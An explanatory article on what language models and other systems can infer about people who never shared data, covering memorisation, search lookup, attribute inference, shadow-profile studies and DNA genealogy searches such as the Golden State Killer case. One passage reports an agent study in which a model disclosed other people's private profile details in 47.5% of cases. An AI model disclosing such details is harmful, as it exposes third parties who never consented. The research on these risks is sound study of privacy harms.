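# What language models can infer about people who never shared their own data

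## How a language model comes to say something about a person

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it by and about people, so it can produce true and sometimes private statements about individuals. Some of those individuals never wrote, posted or uploaded anything, and the material came from relatives, friends, employers and strangers instead. A non-sharer is someone who did not supply the data behind a statement about them. The same problem arose before language models, when police and geneticists began to identify people through the DNA of their relatives.

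Nora Ellery, an invented person, has no online accounts. Her sister Ruth writes on a public support forum about their mother's illness, a rare disease that each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting. Nora's employer, a dental supplier, lists her name, payroll job and town online. A neighbour has posted a photograph of a cherry tree that also shows Nora's front door, house number and ramp. When someone asks a chatbot about Nora, its reply includes the statement that she has an even chance of having inherited her mother's disease. The statement is true, and the chatbot could have produced it by memorisation, lookup or attribute inference.

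### What the model learns from

Training data are the texts, images and other material from which a model learns before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, material from partner organisations, and whatever users, hired trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the volume at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and acknowledges that some of the data may include personal information. Anthropic's (2026) summary of the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may encounter most forms of publicly available online data, in text and images. Ruth's posts, the staff list and the photograph are all data of this kind, and Nora did not produce or publish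 any of them.

During training, the model receives a sentence with a gap, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", and predicts the missing word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that more likely words score higher next time. The model file holds these numbers and no copies of the sentences, as OpenAI stresses, but the numbers can still be enough to regenerate a passage.

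### Memorisation

Suppose Ruth once wrote in a post that she and Nora each had a 50% chance of the disease, and other sites copied it. A model that reproduces her statement from its training data has memorised it.

A language model is much more likely to recall a detail about a person if the detail was repeated in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted made-up biographies in the training data of models they built themselves. Some biographies appeared once, others up to 256 times, and some were left out as a control. When a question already contained most of a biography, the larger of their models could supply or pick out the missing detail almost every time after 16 repetitions. When the question contained only the name, success fell sharply. The same number of repetitions also led to weaker memorization in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one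 of 100 billion, and memorization of biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. At high repetition, a model trained on many paraphrases of a biography did better from the name alone than one trained on exact copies.

This evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to memorise a single line on a staff page, and more likely to memorise a family story that many people retell. The experiment does not establish a threshold for commercial models. They are larger than the models in *Hubble*, which makes memorisation more likely, but they also train on far more text, which makes it less likely.

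### Lookup

Lookup works even if the model's weights contain no trace of Nora. The model runs a web search, or receives a document from the user or the operator, and draws partly on that text to write its reply. A single company can collect text for training and for search separately. Axios reported in December 2024 that OpenAI uses one crawler to gather training data and another for ChatGPT's search function, and that it does not train its foundation models on what the search crawler collects. A website that blocks the training crawler may therefore remain open to search.

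*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, as working from the user's queries, earlier conversation and stored memory as well as retrieved pages. Any of these may contain facts about people other than the user. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), an agent in a shared virtual world had access to profiles of the people it dealt with. The researchers asked one model 80 questions about things that were in the other person's profile but that the person had never said aloud. The model had no instructions about privacy, and it disclosed the information in 47.5% of cases.

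### Attribute inference

Now suppose Ruth wrote only about their mother and mentioned in passing a sister who works in payroll. The staff list includes a payroll officer, Nora, with the same unusual surname in the same town. Medical texts explain how the mother's condition is inherited. Together, these imply that Nora is at risk, though nobody has ever said so. Deriving a fact about a person from information that does not state it is called attribute inference.

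The routes often combine. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of what people think of inferences from their own messages, describes two hops. The first extracts facts from the text, and the second derives further attributes from those facts. The text may contain very little about a derived attribute, in which case the model relies on outside knowledge and on how attributes are distributed across a population. In Nora's case, lookup or memorisation might supply the facts, and the model might then infer the part that matters from them.

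A model can also infer things about a person from much less than a family history. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a small model as it learned from invented biographies, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The model first learned how common each attribute value was in the population, but nothing about any individual. Its performance then reached a long plateau at exactly the level this general knowledge allows, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The model began to connect names with facts only after the plateau.

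Real people's age, job, surname, town and religion are correlated, unlike the attributes in those biographies, and a model that has learned these correlations can apply them to anyone. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) defines the best guess as the value *t* that makes Pr(*t* | *v*) largest, where *v* is everything already known about the person. This is the most common value among people who share the known features. Survey researchers have studied the same operation since the 1970s as imputation, which means filling in data that nobody measured.

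Suppose 30% of adults have some trait, but 80% of people with Nora's job, age and town have it. The best guess is that a random adult doesn't have the trait but Nora does. Guessing yes will be wrong for one in five people like her. The guess about Nora may also change if it is based on different facts about her, because she belongs to many groups and the trait may be common in one and rare in another.

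In a study of prediction models for tables of personal records, Jayaraman and Evans found that most of the inference attacks they examined amounted to imputation. The risk was the same whether or not a person's records had been in the training data. This result does not automatically apply to chatbots, but the reasoning does not depend on the type of model. If the information lies in a pattern across many people's data, leaving one person out hardly changes the pattern.

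*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) says that privacy violations may occur even when the training set contains none of a person's private data, since a model may infer correctly "purely based on correlational data about other people". The paper classes this as an anticipated risk that needs further analysis, and leaks of training data, including things that others had posted about someone, as an observed risk. Its example fits the claim badly, because it imagines a chatbot describing a politician's private life based on the politician's own posts, and much of the surrounding discussion concerns the person typing the prompt. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) has a similar mismatch. It warns that mundane data about others can support sensitive inferences about anyone, but its example is a model that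 placed a Reddit user in Melbourne from the user's own post. Evidence about authors shows that models can draw such conclusions from text, but not how well they do so for someone who wrote nothing, or whether a correct inference wrongs that person.

### Why the answers look alike

Whichever route the model takes, it produces likely words, so the sentence about Nora reads the same. A link to a web page helps only with what the page states. If the link leads to Ruth's post about her mother, the claim about Nora is still an inference.

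A model that correctly completes a person's email address may have guessed it from the prompt rather than memorised it. Researchers had often treated such completions as proof of memorisation, but *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined them. Roughly 80% of the addresses that the models completed from a name were at large public providers, especially Gmail, and nearly all followed the obvious pattern of first name and surname. The models could also complete addresses absent from their training data if the prompt contained enough clues. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases in which the prompt contained few clues, success fell to almost nothing across 32 languages. This is good evidence that a correct answer does not prove memorisation, but weak evidence about how much a large current model memorises, because they tested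 fairly small multilingual models, and only on email addresses and phone numbers. To distinguish memorisation from guessing, an experimenter needs a comparison group whose details were not in the training data, like the biographies that Wei and colleagues held back.

A model may also invent details, and someone who asks about Nora without knowing her cannot tell which details are memorised, inferred or invented. In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, as soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it confidently produced wrong details about people who were not in it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a large open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer them, so a model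 that has not memorised or looked up a birthday can only guess. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. People who never shared their data are likely to be among the rarely mentioned. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people together and may invent details when they have little context.

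As Weidinger and colleagues observe, a leak and an inference may feel the same to the person affected, but a measure against leaks may not prevent inferences, because leaks come from stored training data and inferences come from what the model can work out.

### Four kinds of non-sharer

Nora is a person mentioned, because a staff list written by someone else names her. A model could come to say something about her by any of the three routes. The experiments with planted biographies are the most relevant to her case.

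The neighbour's photograph makes her a person depicted, although it shows her house rather than her face. A model that accepts images can infer things about her from the door number and the ramp, even if nobody has typed her name.

Ruth's sister is connected to Ruth's posts as a relative or associate of the person who wrote them. The posts can be informative about her without mentioning her, because the sisters have the same mother. However the model got the facts about the family, it has to infer facts about one sister from facts about the other.

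Without the list, the photograph and the posts, Nora is still a payroll officer of a certain age in a certain town, and a model can guess things about her from similar people in its training data. This is the case that Weidinger and colleagues had in mind, and it is the hardest to escape because a pattern across thousands of payroll officers remains even after every name is removed. OpenAI states that it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets wherever possible, but this does not remove such patterns. Somebody must still tell the model which features Nora has, however, and the guess can be no more specific than the group those features define.

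### Base rate, precision and recall

A model's accuracy at inferring an attribute means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing without any personal information. The accuracy of guessing depends on the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the relevant population. If 50 people in a town of 1,000 have diabetes, the base rate is 5%, and a program that answers "no" for everybody is right 95% of the time, even though it identifies none of the people with diabetes.

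Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that it correctly finds. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 50 of whom have diabetes, and a model names 40 people as diabetic, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, where names drawn at random would average 5%. Its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Over the whole town it is right 97% of the time, only two points better than always answering "no", so overall accuracy reveals little about how well it identifies people with diabetes. A model that answers only when the evidence is strong can have high precision and low recall, but the low recall does not protect the privacy of the few people it names.

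Published attacks have done worse than guesses made without the model. When Jayaraman and Evans tested several on census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, while two attacks that ignored how common each value is were right 6% of the time. Measuring precision instead of accuracy showed that access to a model can still help. The task was to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas records, and precision was the share of picks that were correct. An adversary with 5,000 similar records to learn from reached 62% by imputation alone (predicting the missing value from those records), and 64% with access to the inner workings of a model trained on such data. With only 50 records, imputation reached 24% and access to the model raised that to 50%, making up for most of what the adversary didn't know about the population.

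## How other people's data carries information about someone absent

In the Texas test, the adversary learned about some people from other people's records. A privacy dependency exists when what one person discloses lets an observer learn something about another. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) sort these cases by whether the two people are connected by a social tie, a similarity or a difference. The distinction matters in practice because a measure that prevents inference through one kind of connection may not prevent it through another.

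### Ties, similarities and differences

In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through that person's relationships with family, friends or other associates. Natalie Ram's 2022 review of the article, in the online law journal Jotwell, lists the forms this can take. The simplest is a passthrough, in which one person hands over information about another, as Nora's employer did by putting her on the staff list. Another is bycatch, in which an observer collects information about one person while gathering it about someone else. An observer may also identify an unknown person through a known one, or treat the tie itself as a reason to extend surveillance. Sometimes neither party knows of the tie, as when a DNA database matches two relatives who have never met.

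People who share data about their friends can expose a very large number of others. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British company, had obtained data from about 70 million US Facebook profiles through an app. The app collected data on the people who installed it and on their Facebook friends, who had given their data to Facebook but not to the app. According to the mathematical model in *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (2023), the reported 270,000 installations would have exposed 68.0 million profiles, or about 250 per installation.

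Police body cameras are harder to classify. Ram gives them as an example of bycatch, which counts as tie-based, but they record whoever walks past, and that person may not be a relative, friend or associate of anyone else in the footage. Either a "tie" includes merely being in the same place, or some bycatch belongs in another category. The neighbour's photo of Nora's front door has the same problem, since a tourist's photo would have exposed just as much.

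In a similarity-based dependency, an observer knows something about certain people and infers that it is also true of someone similar. The similarity may be in the people they associate with, in a characteristic such as age, gender or race, or in a pattern of behaviour that matters only to an advertiser. For example, an observer could guess something about Nora from what is known about other payroll officers, even though none of them has met her.

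If the observer guesses wrong about Nora, the case still fits Barocas and Levy's definition, which depends on how the observer draws the inference, not on whether it is correct. The case would not meet the stricter requirement that the observer learn something, because other people's disclosures have only produced a false belief about her.

In a difference-based dependency, other people's disclosures about themselves reveal how someone differs from them. Suppose Nora is one of six people in an office, and one of the six has reported the firm to the tax authority. With no other information, the chance that it was Nora is one in six. If four colleagues post that it wasn't them, the chance rises to one in two, and if the fifth does too, it was certainly Nora, provided they are all telling the truth. None of them mentioned Nora, and the inference doesn't require them to have anything else in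 common with her.

Ram's review calls this "process of elimination" and lists two other forms. An observer can compare someone with a large number of ordinary people and notice what is unusual, or can treat a refusal to disclose as suspicious. How much a refusal reveals depends heavily on what other people disclose. Suppose 10% of people looking for a flat have unpaid debts, and none of them shows landlords a credit report. If nobody else shows one either, a landlord learns nothing from Nora's silence, and the chance that she has debts is 10%. The chance for anyone who stays silent rises to 18% if half of the people without debts show their reports, and to 53% if nine in ten do, even though Nora's own behaviour hasn't changed.

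Trying to hide can draw more scrutiny. Ram mentions that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, has treated a message's encryption as a reason to keep and analyse it.

Some inferences rely on both a person's social ties and her similarity to the people she knows. Suppose three of Nora's friends belong to the same church, and an observer concludes that she probably does too. The observer has to know who her friends are and assume that friends tend to share a religion. Barocas and Levy class this as an inference from similarity, because it relies on the company she keeps. But hiding her friends' address books could prevent it, though it would not prevent a guess based on her age and town. Most experiments on people outside a social network concern inferences that combine ties and similarity.

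### How much a friend reveals

People who know each other tend to be alike, a pattern called homophily. Goel and Goldstein (2014), in *Predicting Individual Behavior with Social Networks*, describe this similarity as well established, but say it is an open question how useful social data is for prediction compared with the data marketers already had. How much a friend's trait reveals about a person depends on how often the friend has the trait when the person has it, and how often when the person does not.

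Suppose 10% of adults in Nora's town belong to the church. If Nora belongs, any given friend of hers has a 40% chance of belonging. If she doesn't, the chance is 1 in 15. Among 1,000 people in Nora's position, each with one friend, 100 belong to the church, and 40 of them have a friend who belongs. Of the 900 who don't belong, 60 have a friend who does. In total, 100 people have a friend who belongs, and 40 of those people are members themselves. An observer who learns that Nora's friend belongs can therefore raise the estimated probability that Nora belongs from 10% to 40%.

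The same calculation is quicker with odds. A friend of Nora's is six times as likely to belong if Nora belongs as if she does not (0.4 divided by 1/15), so each friend who belongs multiplies the odds that Nora belongs by six. Those odds start at 1 to 9. One such friend raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Two raise them to 36 to 9, or 80%, and three raise them to 216 to 9, or 96%.

Friends who don't belong are also evidence. Each one multiplies the odds that Nora belongs by 9/14 (0.6 divided by 14/15). If three of her ten friends belong, the estimate is 52%. If only one does, it is about 1%, far below the base rate. An observer who sees only the three friends who post about church will be much too confident that she belongs.

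The jump to 96% also requires the friends to be independent evidence. That means that among people who belong to the church, and among people who don't, one friend's membership must not make another's more likely. Real friends often know each other. If Nora's three friends are brothers who always worship together, finding all three in church is no more informative than finding one, and the estimate stays at 40%. An observer who can't tell whether they are brothers has to allow for both possibilities:

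| Chance, before looking, that the three friends count as one | Estimate that Nora belongs once all three turn out to belong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 100% | 40% |

A small doubt has such a large effect because three independent friends would rarely all belong by coincidence. If Nora is not a member, the chance that all three belong is 1 in 3,375 if they are independent and 1 in 15 if they are brothers. Learning that all three belong therefore makes it much more likely that they are brothers.

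Even data from someone very close to the absent person may add nothing to what an observer already knows about them. If Ruth posts the result of her genetic test for their mother's disease, Nora's chance of having inherited it is still one in two whatever the result, because whether one child inherits the gene doesn't affect whether another does.

### Testing predictions about people outside a network

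A shadow profile is a profile of someone without an account, built from data that account holders supplied. The term is often used more loosely. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* (2017), a Facebook bug in 2013 exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users to their friends. Some users then found phone numbers on their profiles that they had never given to Facebook. These people did have accounts, and Facebook had copied the numbers from their friends' contact lists rather than inferring them.

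Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, took the Facebook friendships of students at five US universities and labelled some of the students as non-members. A program then tried to predict whether two non-members known to the same member also knew each other. In the stricter tests, the program learned from some universities and made its predictions at another. Predictions generally improved as more students were members and more members shared their address books. However, Horvát and colleagues had to simulate who would join, and their data contained no personal attributes to predict.

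*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) used the real order in which people joined Friendster, a social network that closed in 2015. This was possible because Friendster numbered its users in sequence and the Internet Archive had saved its public pages. The data covered about 3.4 million public profiles and 11 million friendships between them. The study treated the earliest share of users, *a*, as members of the network and everyone who joined later as non-users. It repeated the test with increasing values of *a* to simulate the network's growth.

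They also varied the share of insiders who disclosed their contacts, *ρ* (rho), setting it at 50%, 70% or 90%. Each insider disclosed either all of their contacts or none, and the researchers deleted the links between non-disclosing insiders and non-users. They made no prediction for non-users left with no links.

The program had to predict a person's sexual orientation as one of six classes, each combining a gender with a stated interest in dating or relationships with men, women or both. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the person later selected on a Friendster profile. The program learned from insiders, using only information about each insider's friends and friends of friends, such as how many there were, their average age, and how many were of each gender, relationship status and orientation. Sarigol and colleagues then gave it the corresponding information for each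 non-user, leaving out the non-user's own age, gender and relationship status.

To compare results across classes of very different sizes, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Random guessing gives a kappa of about 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. Kappa rose with the network's share of the population, with a slope of 0.12 when half of the insiders disclosed their contacts, 0.13 when 70% did and 0.16 when 90% did. A 50-percentage-point increase in that share would therefore raise kappa by 0.06 to 0.08, a modest improvement. Disclosure mattered more for recall than for precision, because it determined how many non-users the program could make predictions about.

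The slope differed greatly between groups. It was at least 0.30 for bisexual women, about 0.1 for gay men, and indistinguishable from zero for lesbians. When 60% of people were users and 90% of those users disclosed their contacts, the program correctly classified 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend among the users. But heterosexual men made up 47% of the million or so users who had stated an interest in men or women. If the non-users had the same mix, always guessing "heterosexual man" would have been right nearly as often.

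Press coverage gave a stronger impression. Gizmodo reported that algorithms could predict sexual orientation "with an accuracy of 60 percent", against 5% for guessing. In the paper, 60% is the highest precision for lesbians in a different test, where everyone had an account and the researchers had only hidden some users' orientation. Recall was between 2% and 4%. Among 10,000 such users, 200 of them lesbians, a program with 60% precision and 4% recall would label about 13 people as lesbians, 8 of them correctly, and miss the other 192 lesbians.

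Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to Friendster, this time including relationship status. He again found that users' data could predict facts about people who had not yet joined. He also found a multiplicative effect, in which more users and more disclosure together improved predictions by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is plausible because a friend is visible to the network only if that friend both joins and discloses contacts. If a non-user has ten friends, 30% of people have joined, and half of those disclose contacts, then 1.5 of the friends are visible on average. Doubling membership raises this to 3, and doubling disclosure as well raises it to 6.

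These predictions can draw on any regular pattern in who knows whom, including differences between friends as well as similarities. Science News reports that married people on Friendster tended to have married friends, but gay men were more likely to be friends with women as well as with other gay men, and straight women were more likely to be friends with men. Science News also listed location and political affiliation among the things that friends' data could accurately predict, but Garcia's study tested neither.

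In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) later tested whether a person's location could be guessed from their contacts. They began with 1,017 randomly chosen accounts and could establish a location for 630 of them. For each person, they looked at contacts who had joined Twitter earlier and had used its phone app, which they took as a sign that those contacts had shared their address books. They guessed that the person lived in the most common city among those contacts. They got the city right 32% of the time, and half of their guesses were within 68.7 km, compared with a median error of 6,309 km for guesses based on randomly chosen users.

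That comparison makes the method look better than it is, since random Twitter users live all over the world and anyone who knew the person's country could guess much closer than 6,309 km. Still, identifying the right city in a third of cases is a substantial result for such a simple rule. When Garcia and colleagues used the same rule to predict the general content of people's Twitter biographies, their predictions were no better overall than ones made from random users. They did better only for people with an above-average number of contacts already on Twitter.

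Every "non-user" in the Friendster and Twitter studies eventually opened an account, and the researchers needed this to check their inferences. The studies also identified friendships from what people did after joining. On Twitter, Garcia and colleagues counted anyone a person had mentioned at least four times in their posts as that person's contact. Someone who never joins leaves no such record, so a company would have to rely on uploaded address books, which may include plumbers and former colleagues as well as friends. People who never join may also differ from people who join late. Garcia and colleagues suggest a better test that would combine companies' contact data with facts that non-users volunteer for research.

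Neither Sarigol and colleagues nor Garcia and colleagues found evidence that companies build such profiles. The University of Konstanz's *Shadow profiles* points out that no social network has published one, so their accuracy is hard to judge from outside.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The most quoted number about absent people comes from *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019). The researchers collected more than 30 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 contacts each user mentioned most often. They asked how well an ideal program could predict a person's next word from that person's own earlier posts, the contacts' earlier posts, or both.

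The researchers measured repetition instead of building such a program. For each point in a person's posts, they found the shortest run of words starting there that had not appeared before. Long runs mean that the person often reuses phrases, which makes the next word less uncertain. To measure what the contacts contribute, they searched for earlier appearances in the contacts' posts instead of the person's own.

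The result is an entropy, *h*, which is the average uncertainty about the next word in bits. A typical value for a person's own posts was 6.6 bits, which is as uncertain as a choice among about 97 equally likely words. The average user had a vocabulary of around 5,000 words. A theorem called Fano's inequality converts the entropy into the highest possible rate of correct guesses, Π, which is the solution of

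*h* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*V* − 1)

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *H*(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. An entropy of 6.6 bits and a vocabulary of 5,000 words give a limit of about 54%. Across the 927 people, the average from their own posts was about 53%.

Posts by eight or nine contacts were enough to match that figure, and posts by ten or more gave a higher limit than the person's own posts. Bagrow and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results for up to 15 contacts and extended it to an unlimited number. The curve levelled off at 60.8% for the contacts alone and at 64.0% for the contacts and the person's own posts together. The well-known 95% is the first of these estimated limits divided by the second, so it doesn't mean that anyone's predictions were correct 95% of the time.

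Both limits are upper bounds on guessing the next word from these posts, and an actual program might fall well short of them. A language model trained on much other text could in principle exceed them by using information from outside the posts. More importantly, the measure gives the name of an illness no more weight than a common word such as "the". Posts can therefore be easy to predict word by word without revealing the writer's religion, and friends may make someone's religion obvious even if that person's phrasing is unpredictable. Bagrow and colleagues suggest that someone could train a language model on the available posts and query it to build a profile, but they did not test this. The University of Vermont's press release mentioned political party and religious commitments but included the words "at least in theory".

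The study's control tests show that much of the 95% has nothing to do with friendship. In one, Bagrow and colleagues replaced each person's contacts with other people's. In the other, they replaced the contacts' posts with random English posts from the same hours. Both levelled off at 51.2%, which is 80% of the 64.0% limit. Strangers' posts get this far because people writing in the same language share common phrases and often discuss the same events. In a fairer comparison that starts from 51.2%, real contacts add 9.6 of the 12.8 percentage points that contacts and the person's own posts add together, or three-quarters. This is still strong evidence that friends' posts contain information specific to a person, but much less of it than the 95% suggests.

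Contacts' posts also might not provide even this much information about someone who had never joined Twitter. All 927 people in the study were active there, and the researchers identified each person's contacts from that person's own posts. Contacts who often mentioned the person were more informative than those who rarely did, whereas how often the person mentioned a contact made almost no difference. Nobody can reply to someone who has never joined, so the exchanges that made contacts most informative would mostly be missing.

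## Identifying people through their relatives' DNA

DNA data show who is related to whom, whereas someone using friends' posts to learn about a person must first find out who the friends are. Genetic genealogy means identifying a person by matching their DNA to relatives in a database and tracing family trees. It became widely known in April 2018, when police in California arrested Joseph James DeAngelo as the Golden State Killer, who had committed at least a dozen murders and about 50 rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. DeAngelo, who later pleaded guilty, had no profile of his own in the genealogy database that police searched.

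### From a crime scene to a name

Police had the Golden State Killer's DNA but didn't know his name. They first searched CODIS, the FBI's network of police DNA databases, and found no match among the more than 13 million people it then covered. A CODIS profile records only 13 to 20 places in the genome. That is enough to recognise a person, and often a parent or sibling, but not to tell a distant cousin from a stranger, as the geneticists Doc Edge and Graham Coop explain in gcbias' *How lucky was the genetic investigation in the Golden State Killer case* (2018).

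Investigators therefore had the sample read again at many more SNPs, which are single letters of DNA that commonly differ between people. Consumer testing companies read hundreds of thousands of the same SNPs, so the investigators could produce a file like the one a customer receives. They opened a personal account on GEDmatch, a website where people who have tested with different companies look for relatives, and uploaded the file. GEDmatch had about 950,000 profiles at the time. The investigators needed no warrant, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, and the site warned users in its privacy policy that their information could be used for purposes other than genealogy.

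The search found 10 to 20 likely relatives, about as distant as third or fourth cousins. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, and fourth cousins share a pair one generation further back. The investigators traced the matches back to ancestors the killer must have shared, then looked for those ancestors' living descendants. A team of five traced the matches back to a couple who lived in the early 1800s and used census records, newspapers and other public data to draw up about 25 family trees with thousands of relatives, according to Route Fifty's *A DNA Database With 2% of The Population Can Be Used to* (2018). Genealogists then usually look for people of the right age who probably lived near the crimes, according to a guide for defence lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

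A family tree can only suggest a suspect, so police secretly tested DNA from a tissue DeAngelo had thrown away. Science News reported that on April 20 his DNA matched DNA from the crime scenes, that on April 23 a second discarded item confirmed the result, and that police arrested him the next day.

Investigators used MyHeritage, a commercial testing company, as well as GEDmatch. The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* reports that the break came after the genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter uploaded the killer's DNA to MyHeritage. She did not tell the company what she was doing, though an FBI lawyer had approved it.

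An earlier search had led investigators to the wrong man. They found that a rare trait in the killer's DNA matched records on Ysearch, an amateur genealogy site with 189,016 profiles. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that one of the profiles belonged to the daughter of a 73-year-old man in Oregon, and a search warrant called it "the closest match ever seen". Her profile made him a suspect in a series of murders. Investigators went to take his DNA, but he was not the killer.

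### How often such a search succeeds

Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, estimated how many people a search like this could reach. Using data on 1.28 million consumer DNA test takers, mostly of northern European descent, they treated each person in turn as unknown and searched for relatives among the rest. They counted only relatives more distant than first cousins, according to *Study*, Ritter's (2018) report for the Associated Press. About 60% of the searches for people of European descent found a match at the level of a third cousin or closer.

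Everyone in this study had taken a DNA test, just as every "non-user" in the Friendster study eventually joined Friendster, so they may not represent people who never share their data. The problem is less serious here, because declining a test doesn't change who someone's great-great-grandparents were. It could still matter if whole families avoid testing, since their members would have fewer relatives in the database. Leaving out close relatives reduces the problem, because people often persuade their immediate family to take a test with them.

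A match to a third cousin can leave many candidates, since the shared ancestors may have hundreds of living descendants. Suppose a genealogist lists 800 people who could have left a DNA sample at a crime scene. If the sample came from a man and half the people listed are men, 400 remain. If one in ten of those is in the right ten-year age range, 40 remain, and if 40% of them lived close enough to the crime, 16 remain. Knowing the exact year of birth instead of a ten-year range would reduce the list to one or two. The published figures vary in the same way. Ritter reports that Erlich and colleagues could narrow the search to 16 or 17 people, while Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* gives one or two.

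Erlich and colleagues also identified a real person, an anonymous woman whose DNA was in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public research collection. They uploaded her DNA to GEDmatch in the format of a consumer test, and it matched two distant cousins, one in North Dakota and one in Wyoming, who shared ancestors four to six generations back. The researchers traced hundreds of those ancestors' descendants, looked for a woman who fitted the participant's age and other public details, and found her in a day.

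Most searches are harder than this one. CeCe Moore, a genealogist who works on police cases, pointed out to Science News that the woman's cousins had already collected part of the family tree. Adoptions, aliases, intermarriage and unknown fathers can send a search in the wrong direction. Moore's colleague Ellen Greytak called the gulf between a match and an identification "absolutely massive". The 60% is therefore the share of people for whom a search would find a useful relative, and investigators could name a smaller share.

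### Why a small database reaches so many people

Erlich and colleagues projected that a DNA database covering only 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population, because people have so many third cousins. For Americans of European descent, 2% meant about 3 million profiles.

In *Cryptic Distant Relatives Are Common in Both Isolated and Cosmopolitan Genetic Samples*, Henn, Hon and colleagues (2012) estimated how many cousins a person has, assuming that every couple has 2.5 children. A person has eight great-grandparents, each with 1.5 siblings on average. Each sibling has 2.5 children, 6.25 grandchildren and about 15.6 great-grandchildren, who are the person's third cousins. That gives 8 × 1.5 × 15.6, or about 190, third cousins. The same calculation gives 7.5 first cousins, 38 second cousins and 940 fourth cousins, so the number multiplies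 by five with each step outward.

More distant cousins share less DNA. Third cousins each inherit on average one-sixteenth of their genome from each of their two shared ancestors, so they share about 2 × (1/16)², or 0.8%, of their DNA. This is usually still detectable because it comes in a few long stretches. Henn and colleagues could detect about 90% of third cousins, which leaves 170 who can be detected, but only 46% of fourth cousins.

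If a database covers a share *c* of the population, each cousin is missing from it with probability 1 − *c*. The chance that all *n* detectable cousins are missing is (1 − *c*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

| Share of the population in the database | Chance of a first cousin (*n* = 7.5) | Chance of a second cousin (*n* = 38) | Chance of a third cousin (*n* = 170) |
|---|---|---|---|
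| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 17% | 57% |
| 1% | 7% | 32% | 82% |
| 2% | 14% | 54% | 97% |

If all 190 third cousins were detectable, the chance of finding at least one would be 61% in a database covering 0.5% of the population and 98% in one covering 2%. EFF estimates that GEDmatch's 1.45 million users in 2020 were about 0.5% of American adults, so the formula's 61% is close to the success rate Erlich and colleagues found in a database of similar size. The formula also explains why police could find nobody among 13 million CODIS profiles but succeeded with fewer than a million on GEDmatch. CODIS markers can reveal only very close relatives, and people have few of those.

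The agreement is closer than the assumptions justify. With two children per couple instead of 2.5, a person would have only 64 third cousins, and the chance of a match would fall to about a quarter at 0.5% coverage and just over two-thirds at 2%. Henn and colleagues also assume that every child survives to have children and that people choose partners at random. The formula further assumes that each cousin joins independently, but a few enthusiastic families may supply many of the profiles while others supply none.

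Coverage also differs between ethnic groups. GEDmatch's users are mostly Americans of European ancestry, and Edge and Coop warn that recent immigrants and people of other backgrounds are likely to find fewer relatives there. If one in 2,000 members of a group had joined, the chance of finding a third cousin would be about 8%. Relatives can be easier to find in small communities whose members have long married one another. Henn and colleagues found that 99% of people of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry had at least one detectable distant cousin in a sample of only 300.

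### Reconstructing a parent who gave no sample

In all of these searches, the investigators had DNA from the person they wanted to identify and used relatives' data to find the name. Geneticists can also work out part of the DNA of someone who has left no sample. They call this Mendelian imputation, after Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance.

At most places in the genome, a person has two copies of the DNA, one from each parent. Suppose the DNA at one of these places comes in two versions, A and a, and one sibling has AA while the other has aa. Each parent must have passed an A to the first sibling and an a to the second, so both parents are Aa, although neither has given a sample.

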